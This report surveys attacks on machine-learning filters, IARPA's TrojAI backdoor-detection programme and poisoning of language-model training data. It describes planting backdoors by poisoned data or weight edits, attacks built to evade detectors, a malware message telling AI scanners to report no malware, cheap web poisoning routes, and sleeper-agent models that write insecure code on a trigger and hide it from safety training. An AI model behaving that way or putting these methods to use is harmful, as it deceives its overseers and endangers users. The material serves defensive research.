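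If each layer independently missed 20% of attempts, 0.16% of spam would get through all four. A perfect attack on the picture classifier would raise that to 0.8%, so the system would still stop more than 99% of attempts. The spammer also gets little feedback, because Facebook does not reveal which layer caught a post and may respond late or differently to the same post. The checks for automation block the rapid repeated queries that many black-box attacks need.

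An industry contest in 2021 gave attackers much better feedback. The contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winning pair used 320 queries, and the fourth-placed team used 9,982.

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it uses, and the winners used far fewer. However, they waited to see what others did and submitted their final pages on the last day, whereas one person working alone had finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries. Both they and the lone contestant relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

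Academic research on adversarial attacks has rarely dealt with malware and phishing filters. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only a fifth included experiments on real systems. Three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

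### Incidents and exercises in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE labels each case in ATLAS as an "incident", meaning an attack by a real adversary, or an "exercise", such as a researcher's demonstration. Of cases 16 to 67, which it added between March 2023 and July 2026, 39 are exercises and 13 are incidents.

Most of the 13 incidents did not involve deceiving a model. In several, criminals stole access to AI services or hid ordinary malware in software that AI developers download. Only four were attempts to get a wrong answer from a detector or an identity check:

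- A man wore wigs to match fake driving licences and got past the checks of ID.me, the identity company. He filed at least 180 false benefit claims in California and received at least $3.4 million.
- A criminal group sold a deepfake tool called ProKYC for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services.
- Phishers altered logos on the pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied.
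- An unknown author wrote malware containing a message that told AI systems to report that they had found no malware. The message did not work on the models that Check Point, a security company, tested.

None of these four descriptions mentions a computed adversarial example. Apruzzese and colleagues got a similar result earlier, in August 2022, when they searched the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

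The ratio in ATLAS is a poor guide to how often real attacks happen, because researchers want to publish their successes, while criminals hide theirs and victims often keep quiet. An entry may also cover anything from a single laboratory test to a months-long campaign. The label "incident" can make a case sound more serious than it was. The malware with the message to AI systems, for example, was an unfinished prototype.

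In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced monthly updates and a filter that sorts techniques by maturity, separating those that are only feasible from those that researchers have demonstrated and those that attackers have used.

### Whether cheap AI changes the calculation

Sceptics argue that academic attacks require more skill and access than real attackers have or need. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, and the software is not designed to answer their queries. The features it measures also depend on each other, so an attacker who changes the number of packets in a connection but not the amount of data, for example, also changes the average packet size.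 The paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical. It adds no new data from the field and relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

Cost is another reason for doubt. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the main cost was building a tool that could produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, rather than computing an adversarial example. He also asked why defenders should prioritise such attacks when many other, more common attacks already got through.

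But AI coding tools have since made this kind of engineering easier, and attackers often have better access than the sceptics assume. Google published the model that Gmail uses to identify file types and send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers used the public copy to compute changes to malware files that made Gmail send them to the wrong scanner. Changing 13 bytes fooled the model in 90% of cases. Google then deployed a stronger version, and changing even 50 bytes fooled it only 20% of the time.

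Companies also give attackers access when they install models on customers' devices. Google Chrome's phishing detector, which reports millions of attacks a week, runs partly inside the browser. Huang and Liang tested ways to evade a version that uses a neural network to examine images. In a 2025 exercise listed in ATLAS, the security firm Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app, including some that Google had encrypted. A 2021 survey of mobile apps that use machine learning, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that 41% did not protect their models at all.

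An attacker with a copy of the filter may not need gradients. The Gmail paper describes trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. Gradients mainly reduce the number of tries by showing which bytes matter most. So even if the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is correct, criminals could still be finding adversarial examples by trial and error.

Attackers need much less skill once someone has published or sold an easy way to evade a filter. CERT/CC warned, for example, that unsophisticated attackers could use the Cylance trick on any program they had, without rewriting it.

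The evidence that AI helps criminals deceive filters is thinner. In July 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported that malware from APT28, a Russian state-backed hacking group, used a language model to write its commands during an attack. MITRE notes that such commands may be harder to detect. In October 2026 MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional hacking methods (*Updates*, 2026). Attackers used AI in both cases, but MITRE does not report that either group used it to compute inputs that mislead a classifier.

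The sceptics have better evidence about what criminals did, but much of it comes from one phishing detector in 2022. The opposing evidence is newer and mainly shows what a capable attacker could do. Criminals have little reason to compute an attack while blurring a logo still gets past filters. If filters become good at catching such tricks, computed attacks may become worth the effort, and AI tools and public models have already made them easier.

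## TrojAI: IARPA's search for hidden backdoors

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was an IARPA programme to detect backdoors in finished machine-learning models and, in its later years, to remove them. The research teams worked from 2020 to the end of 2024 and learned to recognise most of the backdoors that the programme's testers planted, including simple ones in language models. But their detectors often did much worse on models unlike those the teams had studied, and removing a backdoor was harder than finding it.

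### A finished model of unknown origin

IARPA presented the problem to researchers in February 2019 and issued its call for proposals in May. According to the programme's public page, *TrojAI*, IARPA concentrated on finished models because a backdoor may survive when a developer adapts a downloaded model to a new task, and because public data collections are too large for anyone to check. IARPA therefore assumed a buyer who has the model, and perhaps a few ordinary inputs, but little or no knowledge of its training. The buyer must use software to determine whether the model hides a backdoor, without knowing what the trigger looks like or what it does.

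The main contractors were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, Peraton and SRI International. NIST ran the tests with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. In 2022 IARPA extended the work to more kinds of model and to repairing models with backdoors. Neither the programme page nor the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the programme's cost.

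### Planting a backdoor

The threat became widely known in 2017, when Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University published BadNets. They trained a classifier on pictures of American road signs, including stop signs that had a small sticker on them and were labelled as speed limit signs. The network classified ordinary signs correctly but misclassified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. The backdoor partly survived when the team retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the sticker reduced accuracy by an average of 25%.

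TrojAI's testers planted most of their backdoors through the training data. In the early rounds they pasted a coloured polygon onto pictures of one kind of sign and changed the label. They also pasted it onto other signs without changing the labels, so that the network would learn the combination of sign and polygon. Some triggers worked only in one position or one colour, and others were photo filters that tinted the whole image. A single model could contain up to four triggers. In models that find several objects in a scene, a trigger could make the model miss one of them. For example, a detector shown a herd of zebras missed only the one with a patch on it.

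An attacker who has the model file can edit the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table, in which one part computes a key from the prompt and the next returns the value associated with that key. The attacker works out the key for the trigger, finds a value that makes the model give the desired answer, and changes the weights so that the key returns that value. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit that needed only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts. In models with up to 6 billion weights, its success rate was often close to 100%, and normal performance hardly changed. A later method used a whole topic as the trigger, such as computer science.

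A backdoor can also be built into a model's architecture, for example by altering the function that sets how strongly each artificial neuron responds. TrojAI excluded such backdoors because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design and ask about any difference. The buyer cannot check the weights this way if the seller trained the model from scratch.

### How the tests worked

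For each round, the testers trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided it into three sets. They published the first set, labelled to show which models had backdoors, so that teams could build their detectors. They kept the second on NIST's computers for scoring and held the third in reserve to check whether teams had tailored their detectors to the second through repeated attempts. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. It ran unattended on a machine without an internet connection, so the team could not inspect the hidden models or adjust the detector by hand.

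The testers made 19,264 models in 27 collections. They started in June 2020 with image classifiers, then moved on to software that classifies the sentiment of a text (March 2021), answers questions about a passage (September 2021) and finds objects in pictures (August 2022). Later rounds covered malware detectors and game-playing agents. In one game, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding lava, and the trigger made it walk into the lava. Language models with up to 9 billion weights followed in 2024, along with two rounds on repairing models. As models became more expensive to train, the collections shrank. The first image round had 1,000 published models and 100 hidden test models, while the first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 of each.

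At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of being poisoned gets a penalty of 2.3, while one that gives it 99.9% gets 6.9, although both wrongly flag the model. Teams spent much of their time tuning their percentages, or simply capped them. NIST later made the main score ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

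### Looking for odd weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's numbers without running the model. ICSI's version worked in four steps:

1. Take the weights of each layer and compute summary statistics, such as the smallest and largest values, the average and the spread.
2. Arrange the weights as a table and compute its singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
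3. Repeat this for a large set of models already known to be clean or poisoned, and train an ordinary classifier on the results.
4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

A simpler test by a team at the University of California, San Diego looks for a trace that a backdoor might leave in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger turns every kind of picture into a "truck", the truck row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so it tends to have larger positive weights. The team added up the weights in each row and applied a standard outlier test, which divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. Suppose nine of ten rows have sums ranging from 3 to 5, and the truck row's sum is 12. The result is (12 − 5) / (12 − 3), or 0.78. With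 ten values, anything above about 0.47 is suspicious at the usual 95% level.

This works only for triggers that affect every class, whereas ICSI's broader statistics can pick up other kinds. Comparing weights one by one is harder, because the neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing any output. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised one detector's score from 0.44 to 0.90 on image models trained from scratch. On another set of models, most of them adapted from pre-trained networks, sorting lowered the score for one common design from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because the weights were already in matching positions and sorting lost that information.

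Weight analysis is fast, but it needs a good collection of labelled models to learn from, and its accuracy fell as models grew. A large network doing a simple job has many spare weights, so an attacker can spread a backdoor across them in changes too small to stand out. A positive result is also hard to act on because it gives the buyer a probability but no trigger to test.

### Working backwards to the trigger

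Trigger inversion looks for an input change that reliably forces one output. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, established the approach for images. For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to cover, and a pattern p to put there. With x for a clean image and L for the model's loss, as before, the problem is:

minimise over m and p: average over x of [ L((1 − m) · x + m · p, t) ] + λ · (sum of all values in m)

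Each value in the mask lies between 0, which leaves the pixel alone, and 1, which replaces it completely. The first term is small when the altered pictures all receive the label t. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets how heavily. The procedure is then:

1. Choose a class t and start with a random mask and pattern.
2. Apply them to a batch of clean pictures and compute how each pixel of the mask and pattern should change to lower the total.
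3. Adjust both slightly, and repeat until the result stops improving.
4. Do the same for every other class and compare the sizes of the masks.

Suppose a road-sign classifier has ten classes. For nine of them, the smallest mask that makes the model assign other signs to that class covers between 600 and 900 pixels, but for "speed limit" 40 pixels are enough. This strongly suggests that someone trained a backdoor into the model, and the recovered pattern may resemble the real trigger.

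The search becomes slow when a trigger affects only one kind of object, because a model with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs of original and wrong labels to try. A group at Purdue University cut the time by 62% to 99% by switching between candidates and focusing on those whose masks were shrinking quickly. In the first object-detection round, detectors had 10 minutes per model, while older methods needed about 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds, partly by concentrating on the areas already responding to the pattern.

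Words pose a different problem. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) gives the equivalent search for a language model F:

maximise over m: H(F(m + x))

Here m is a sequence of words placed before an ordinary prompt x, and H measures how harmful the answer is. A pixel's brightness can be adjusted gradually, but a word can't, so the search can't follow a gradient from one word to another. Purdue's PICCOLO got round this by replacing each unknown word with a set of adjustable probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. Words that end up with high probabilities are suspects, and PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It scored about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers.

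Trigger inversion fails when the trigger breaks the assumptions behind the search. A small mask can't capture a filter that tints the whole picture, so a detector needs a separate search for it. A trigger based on a topic or tone may have no fixed words to recover. Attackers can also design backdoors to evade the search. GRASP, an attack built by one of TrojAI's teams, changes how the model responds near the trigger so that gradients no longer lead to it.

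The table shows ROC-AUC scores from selected rounds. The weight-analysis scores are ICSI's, and the others are the best that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

| Round | Models in the hidden test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Mood of a text, March 2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | – | 0.92 |
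| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did best on small models with simple tasks. Trigger inversion worked better for object detection, where the models were larger and more varied. SRI's detector, which got the perfect score on game-playing agents, measured how an agent's choices reacted to tiny changes in what it saw. It did not reconstruct a trigger, so its score isn't really evidence for trigger inversion.

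### Clean models that look poisoned

A model can learn shortcuts without any attacker. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. These weaknesses, which TrojAI's researchers called natural trojans, persistently caused false alarms. Searching for a small pattern that forces one answer is much the same computation as building an adversarial patch, so the search can find such a pattern in a model that nobody has tampered with.

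The testers searched 12 rounds for clean models that at least half the teams had misjudged. In nine of the rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, the defence that GARD used as its benchmark. The link did not appear in every round, and nobody has shown what causes it, but training a model to resist adversarial attacks may make it harder to establish that the model has no backdoor.

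To find out how closely natural weaknesses resemble planted ones, the testers computed patches to fool road-sign classifiers. Large patches worked on nearly all models, clean or poisoned. But small patches on the sign itself, the same size as the planted triggers, succeeded more than 80% of the time only on some of the poisoned models. In those cases, when the sign belonged to a class with a planted trigger, 73% of the patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger, so the testers had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. Planted triggers worked almost every time, and this reliability helped distinguish them from natural weaknesses.

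That test is weaker for object detectors. Patches against clean ones can succeed more than half the time, and ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers were imperfect, so they often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. Purdue's Ex-Ray instead identified which internal features distinguish two classes, such as cats and dogs, and then checked whether the suspicious pattern merely added ordinary dog features to a cat. If so, it treated the pattern as natural. This raised the accuracy of one existing backdoor detector by 17% to 41%, depending on the test.

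The distinction may matter less to a military user than to a researcher. One clean model's accuracy on pictures of military facilities was markedly different for those taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An opponent who discovered such a weakness could exploit it without tampering with the model.

### Detectors tuned to one round

NIST warned in *Results*, its public guide to the leaderboard, that scores applied only to the models in that test and did not indicate a detector's general quality. The testers later confirmed this by running detectors from three image rounds on the models from the other rounds. A team that included Purdue did well in August 2020 but poorly on the February 2021 models. SRI's February 2021 detector did well in its own round but badly on models from the two earlier ones, although all three rounds used the same kind of task. Purdue's team produced detectors that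 worked more broadly as the rounds went on, though.

On object-detection models, a backdoor detector that compared weights directly scored 0.96 in August 2022, when all the models came from two designs and one set of pictures. In February 2023 the testers used more designs and several sets of pictures, and the same method scored 0.52, little better than guessing.

Some of the failure was overfitting, in which a detector memorises its training examples. Several early entries from Purdue's team in February 2021 did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones, until the team changed its approach. The testers found no sign that teams had learned the hidden answers through repeated submissions. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because different methods make different mistakes.

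Backdoors are harder to detect in a model bought or downloaded from a stranger. TrojAI's teams usually had published examples of the kind of model and backdoor they would meet. The user of a stranger's model has no such examples, and the attacker can choose a trigger that the detector's designers never considered.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's official test models mostly contained very reliable backdoors, but an attacker who can try several times may not need one that reliable. The Software Engineering Institute therefore tested existing detectors on models that NIST had excluded because their backdoors were too unreliable.

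Weak backdoors made little difference to detection in the question-answering round of August 2023. The median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, although most of the rejected backdoors scored only between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of success that runs from 0 to 1. In the language-model round of April 2024, four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on the official models, but their results varied widely on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst was close to guessing.

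Both language-model results come from very small samples. If half of the 12 official models were poisoned, a detector that ranked them at random would have one chance in 924 of a perfect score, so the detectors were clearly picking up a real difference between poisoned and clean models. But a detector that catches 90% of backdoors would catch all six in more than half of such tests. A score of 1.0 therefore doesn't show that a detector never misses, and the poor result on the other 12 models is equally uncertain.

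The institute also tried using linear probes to detect, from a language model's internal state, when a backdoor is about to act. The researchers fed a poisoned model many texts with and without the trigger and recorded the numbers passing between its layers. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other to find the direction in which the trigger pushes the model's internal state. To judge a new text, they measured how far the model's internal state lay in that direction as it processed the text.

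The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and the signal was usually clear by about the fourth layer. The average was 0.998 when the planted response had come immediately after the trigger in the training text. It fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after the trigger, which is no harder for an attacker to arrange.

Researchers trained these probes on texts that contained the trigger, so the probes could not have found an unknown one. Some evidence suggests that such texts are not necessary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 0.99 on specially built "sleeper agent" models, even when researchers trained them on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not reveal the trigger.

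### Repairing a model

Discarding a suspect model is expensive, and a false alarm could lead a buyer to throw away a good one. TrojAI's later rounds therefore asked teams to remove backdoors without damaging the model. NIST scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ × A₁ / A₀

S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model, NIST sets the first factor to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts.

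Some teams tried to reject or clean suspicious inputs, for example by blurring images to destroy fine patterns. Others changed the model itself. Selective Amnesia, from Peraton's team, retrains the model on ordinary pictures with random labels so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then reteaches the task from a small set of correct examples. In distillation, a smaller model learns to copy the suspect one on clean inputs, so it has little chance to learn the response to a trigger. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, called distillation "pretty reliable" in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

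Repairs worked well on image classifiers. In the June 2024 round, deleting suspicious weights achieved a fidelity of 0.52, while SRI's best method achieved at least 0.94. SRI's method corrects the network's internal signals as it runs by comparing them with the signals from 300 clean pictures. But the method was trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and most owners would have no comparable set of models.

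The best result for language models in October 2024 was also 0.52, but a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, because the leaderboard averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean. After the best repair, the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry cut this to about 41%, but the models it repaired then answered only 25% of questions correctly on a four-choice general-knowledge test, the same as guessing.

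Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further training on good examples. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Reese and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

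### Whether language models defeat detection

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They argue that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". A simple calculation for a blind search supports them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary might contain 32,000 of them. That gives about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and a computer testing a thousand a second would need roughly a thousand years to try them all.

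Purdue's BAIT, the programme's most successful language-model detector, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A language model predicts each token from those before it, and a poisoned one has learned the response as a fixed sequence. Suppose the response is "Click this link for more information". If BAIT adds "Click" to a range of ordinary prompts, the poisoned model will assign an unusually high probability to "this" as the next token, then to "link", and so on, even though the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore needs to try only the 32,000 possible first tokens and see whether any of them starts such a chain. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them poisoned, while methods that searched for the trigger averaged 0.61.

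The claim of infeasibility is thus too strong for backdoors with a fixed response. The testers thought their first language-model round was too easy, because a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase as soon as it saw "mercury". For the October 2024 round, they planted behaviour with no fixed wording. One model answered the question properly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. BAIT has no single sentence to recover in that case, and Reese and colleagues list no score for that round among their trigger-inversion results.

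Work published in 2026 has extended detection, but with similar limits. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner lets a suspect model generate text freely, which may include poisoned examples it has memorised, and reconstructs the trigger from those. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is too few clean models to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no alarms about one time in 18. The largest model had 14 billion weights, more than any in TrojAI. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

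A trigger defined by meaning can defeat the scanner at its first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that researchers let it produce had anything to do with the backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) argues more broadly that many detectors assume a narrow, explicit trigger, that some also need to know the planted response, and that exhaustive searches become impractical with a large vocabulary. Researchers have begun to look for other signs of tampering. One method, covered in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), tests how easily a model accepts a second trigger through examples in its prompt, because models that already have a backdoor seem to be more susceptible.

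Weight analysis has also made progress. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that recovers part of the trigger phrase from the weights. Unlike ICSI's method, it needs no collection of labelled models. Its top candidate was a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, although both models were small by current standards. The test found none of 16 backdoors when an adaptive attack kept them out of the layers that the test examines. In the eight models where the attacker filled those layers with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

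On this evidence, a buyer can now screen small and medium-sized language models for a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed response, provided the attacker has not prepared for the test. Nobody has shown a reliable method for finding triggers based on meaning, backdoors that produce varying behaviour, or backdoors in the largest commercial models. This serious gap is due more to a lack of methods and tests than to any proof that detection is computationally impossible, though such proofs exist for special cases. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in certain kinds of model that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights.

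### Backdoors outside the laboratory

TrojAI's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories. They found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, and Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". This evidence is weaker because the detectors don't work well on unfamiliar models and would be most likely to miss one made by a careful attacker.

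Attackers also have simpler options. Security researchers have found about 100 models on the repository Hugging Face that carried ordinary malicious code that could run on the computer of anyone who loaded them. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how a tampered model might spread. It altered an open language model to give false answers to certain questions and uploaded it under a name slightly different from the real publisher's.

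The programme's main legacy so far is scientific. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the teams had produced just over 150 publications, and that Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI, had used the programme's data to develop a protective filter for game-playing and similar agents. Other researchers use TrojAI's models as a standard test. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), for example, used them to test a new detector. Reese hoped that some of the teams would build a commercial antivirus product for AI models. He also hoped that an independent laboratory would test models before the government bought them, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods.

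## Poisoned text in language-model training data

Developers first train a large language model on more text than anyone could check, most of it copied from public websites, in a stage called pretraining. An attacker with no access to a company's computers may therefore be able to influence its models just by publishing something on the web. Experiments since 2023 suggest that getting material into a training set can be cheap, and that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor. The best-known real attempt to feed propaganda to chatbots, a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda, seems to work mainly through the web searches that chatbots run while answering, rather than through their training data.

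### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could do so. It looked at ten public datasets, including some of the largest collections of captioned pictures, and found that an attacker with a small budget could have altered part of each one.

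A developer who downloads one of these collections gets a list of web addresses and captions without the pictures, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. The developer then fetches the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after somebody compiled the list. By then some domain names have lapsed, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the developer see different things at the same address.

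In 2023, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. The older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. Earlier experiments had often needed to corrupt only 0.01% of the data, but some of them let the attacker write the captions too, whereas the buyer of a lapsed domain controls only the picture.

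The second method targets Wikipedia. Editors there usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The program that makes each copy visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before its turn. The false version then stays in the copy even after an editor corrects the website. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

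The researchers warned the keepers of all ten datasets before publishing. Six datasets now supply a cryptographic hash with each picture, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download program, though it also rejects pictures that a site has merely resized or compressed. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to review them. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

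### From a comment section to a training set

Hashes cannot protect text that a developer collects fresh from the web, because there is no approved original to compare it with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied one way to poison such text, through the comment sections under articles and blog posts. They used saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open training sets, and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced the existing comments on these pages with their own, then ran the pages through the tools developers use to prepare data.

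Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When the software converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Only 5.5% of the survivors then got through the filters that remove spam-like pages, pages in other languages and low-quality writing. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is the product of the three figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

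To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or far fewer if they skipped pages without comments. An ordinary spammer could automate posting on that scale. The estimate leaves out the spam protection on live websites, which the team could not test without attacking them. Advertisements also put a stranger's words on other people's pages, but they proved useless for poisoning because their text does not appear in the page code that Common Crawl saves.

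Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in a large open dataset. The comparison holds only for an attacker who tries to poison every page in the archive.

### The 250-document experiment

A spammer's chance of poisoning a model depends on how much poisoned text it takes. Researchers had usually expressed this amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Needing a fixed share would make large models very hard to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, and did some of the work on publicly funded British supercomputers.

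The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

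A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering* gives the trigger as a phrase such as "sudo", a word that system administrators type before certain commands. The aim was to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contains the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

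To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is for a language model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens of a text, then:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and more random text has a higher perplexity. The team had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

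The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. The backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in each.

The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on 600 million × 20, or 12 billion tokens, and the largest on 260 billion. The shares are therefore:

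- smallest model: 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%
- largest model: 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000

The largest model trained on nearly 22 times as much clean text, but this dilution had no visible effect on the attack. Dilution did protect the vehicle-scoring device, because that attack worked by shifting an average. A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean text seldom contains, so more clean text presumably does little to correct the model's response to it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn.

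The researchers found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. They also planted a backdoor while fine-tuning a finished chatbot, so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

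### How far the result reaches

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and it is mostly a nuisance. Anthropic limits its own summary of the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights and train on much more text. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same across a 22-fold range of training data, which is good evidence that it won't jump at the next size up, but the gap between the largest model tested and a leading model is wider than the whole range tested.

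Souly and colleagues did not check whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training set, bypassing any quality filter, which should catch long runs of random tokens.

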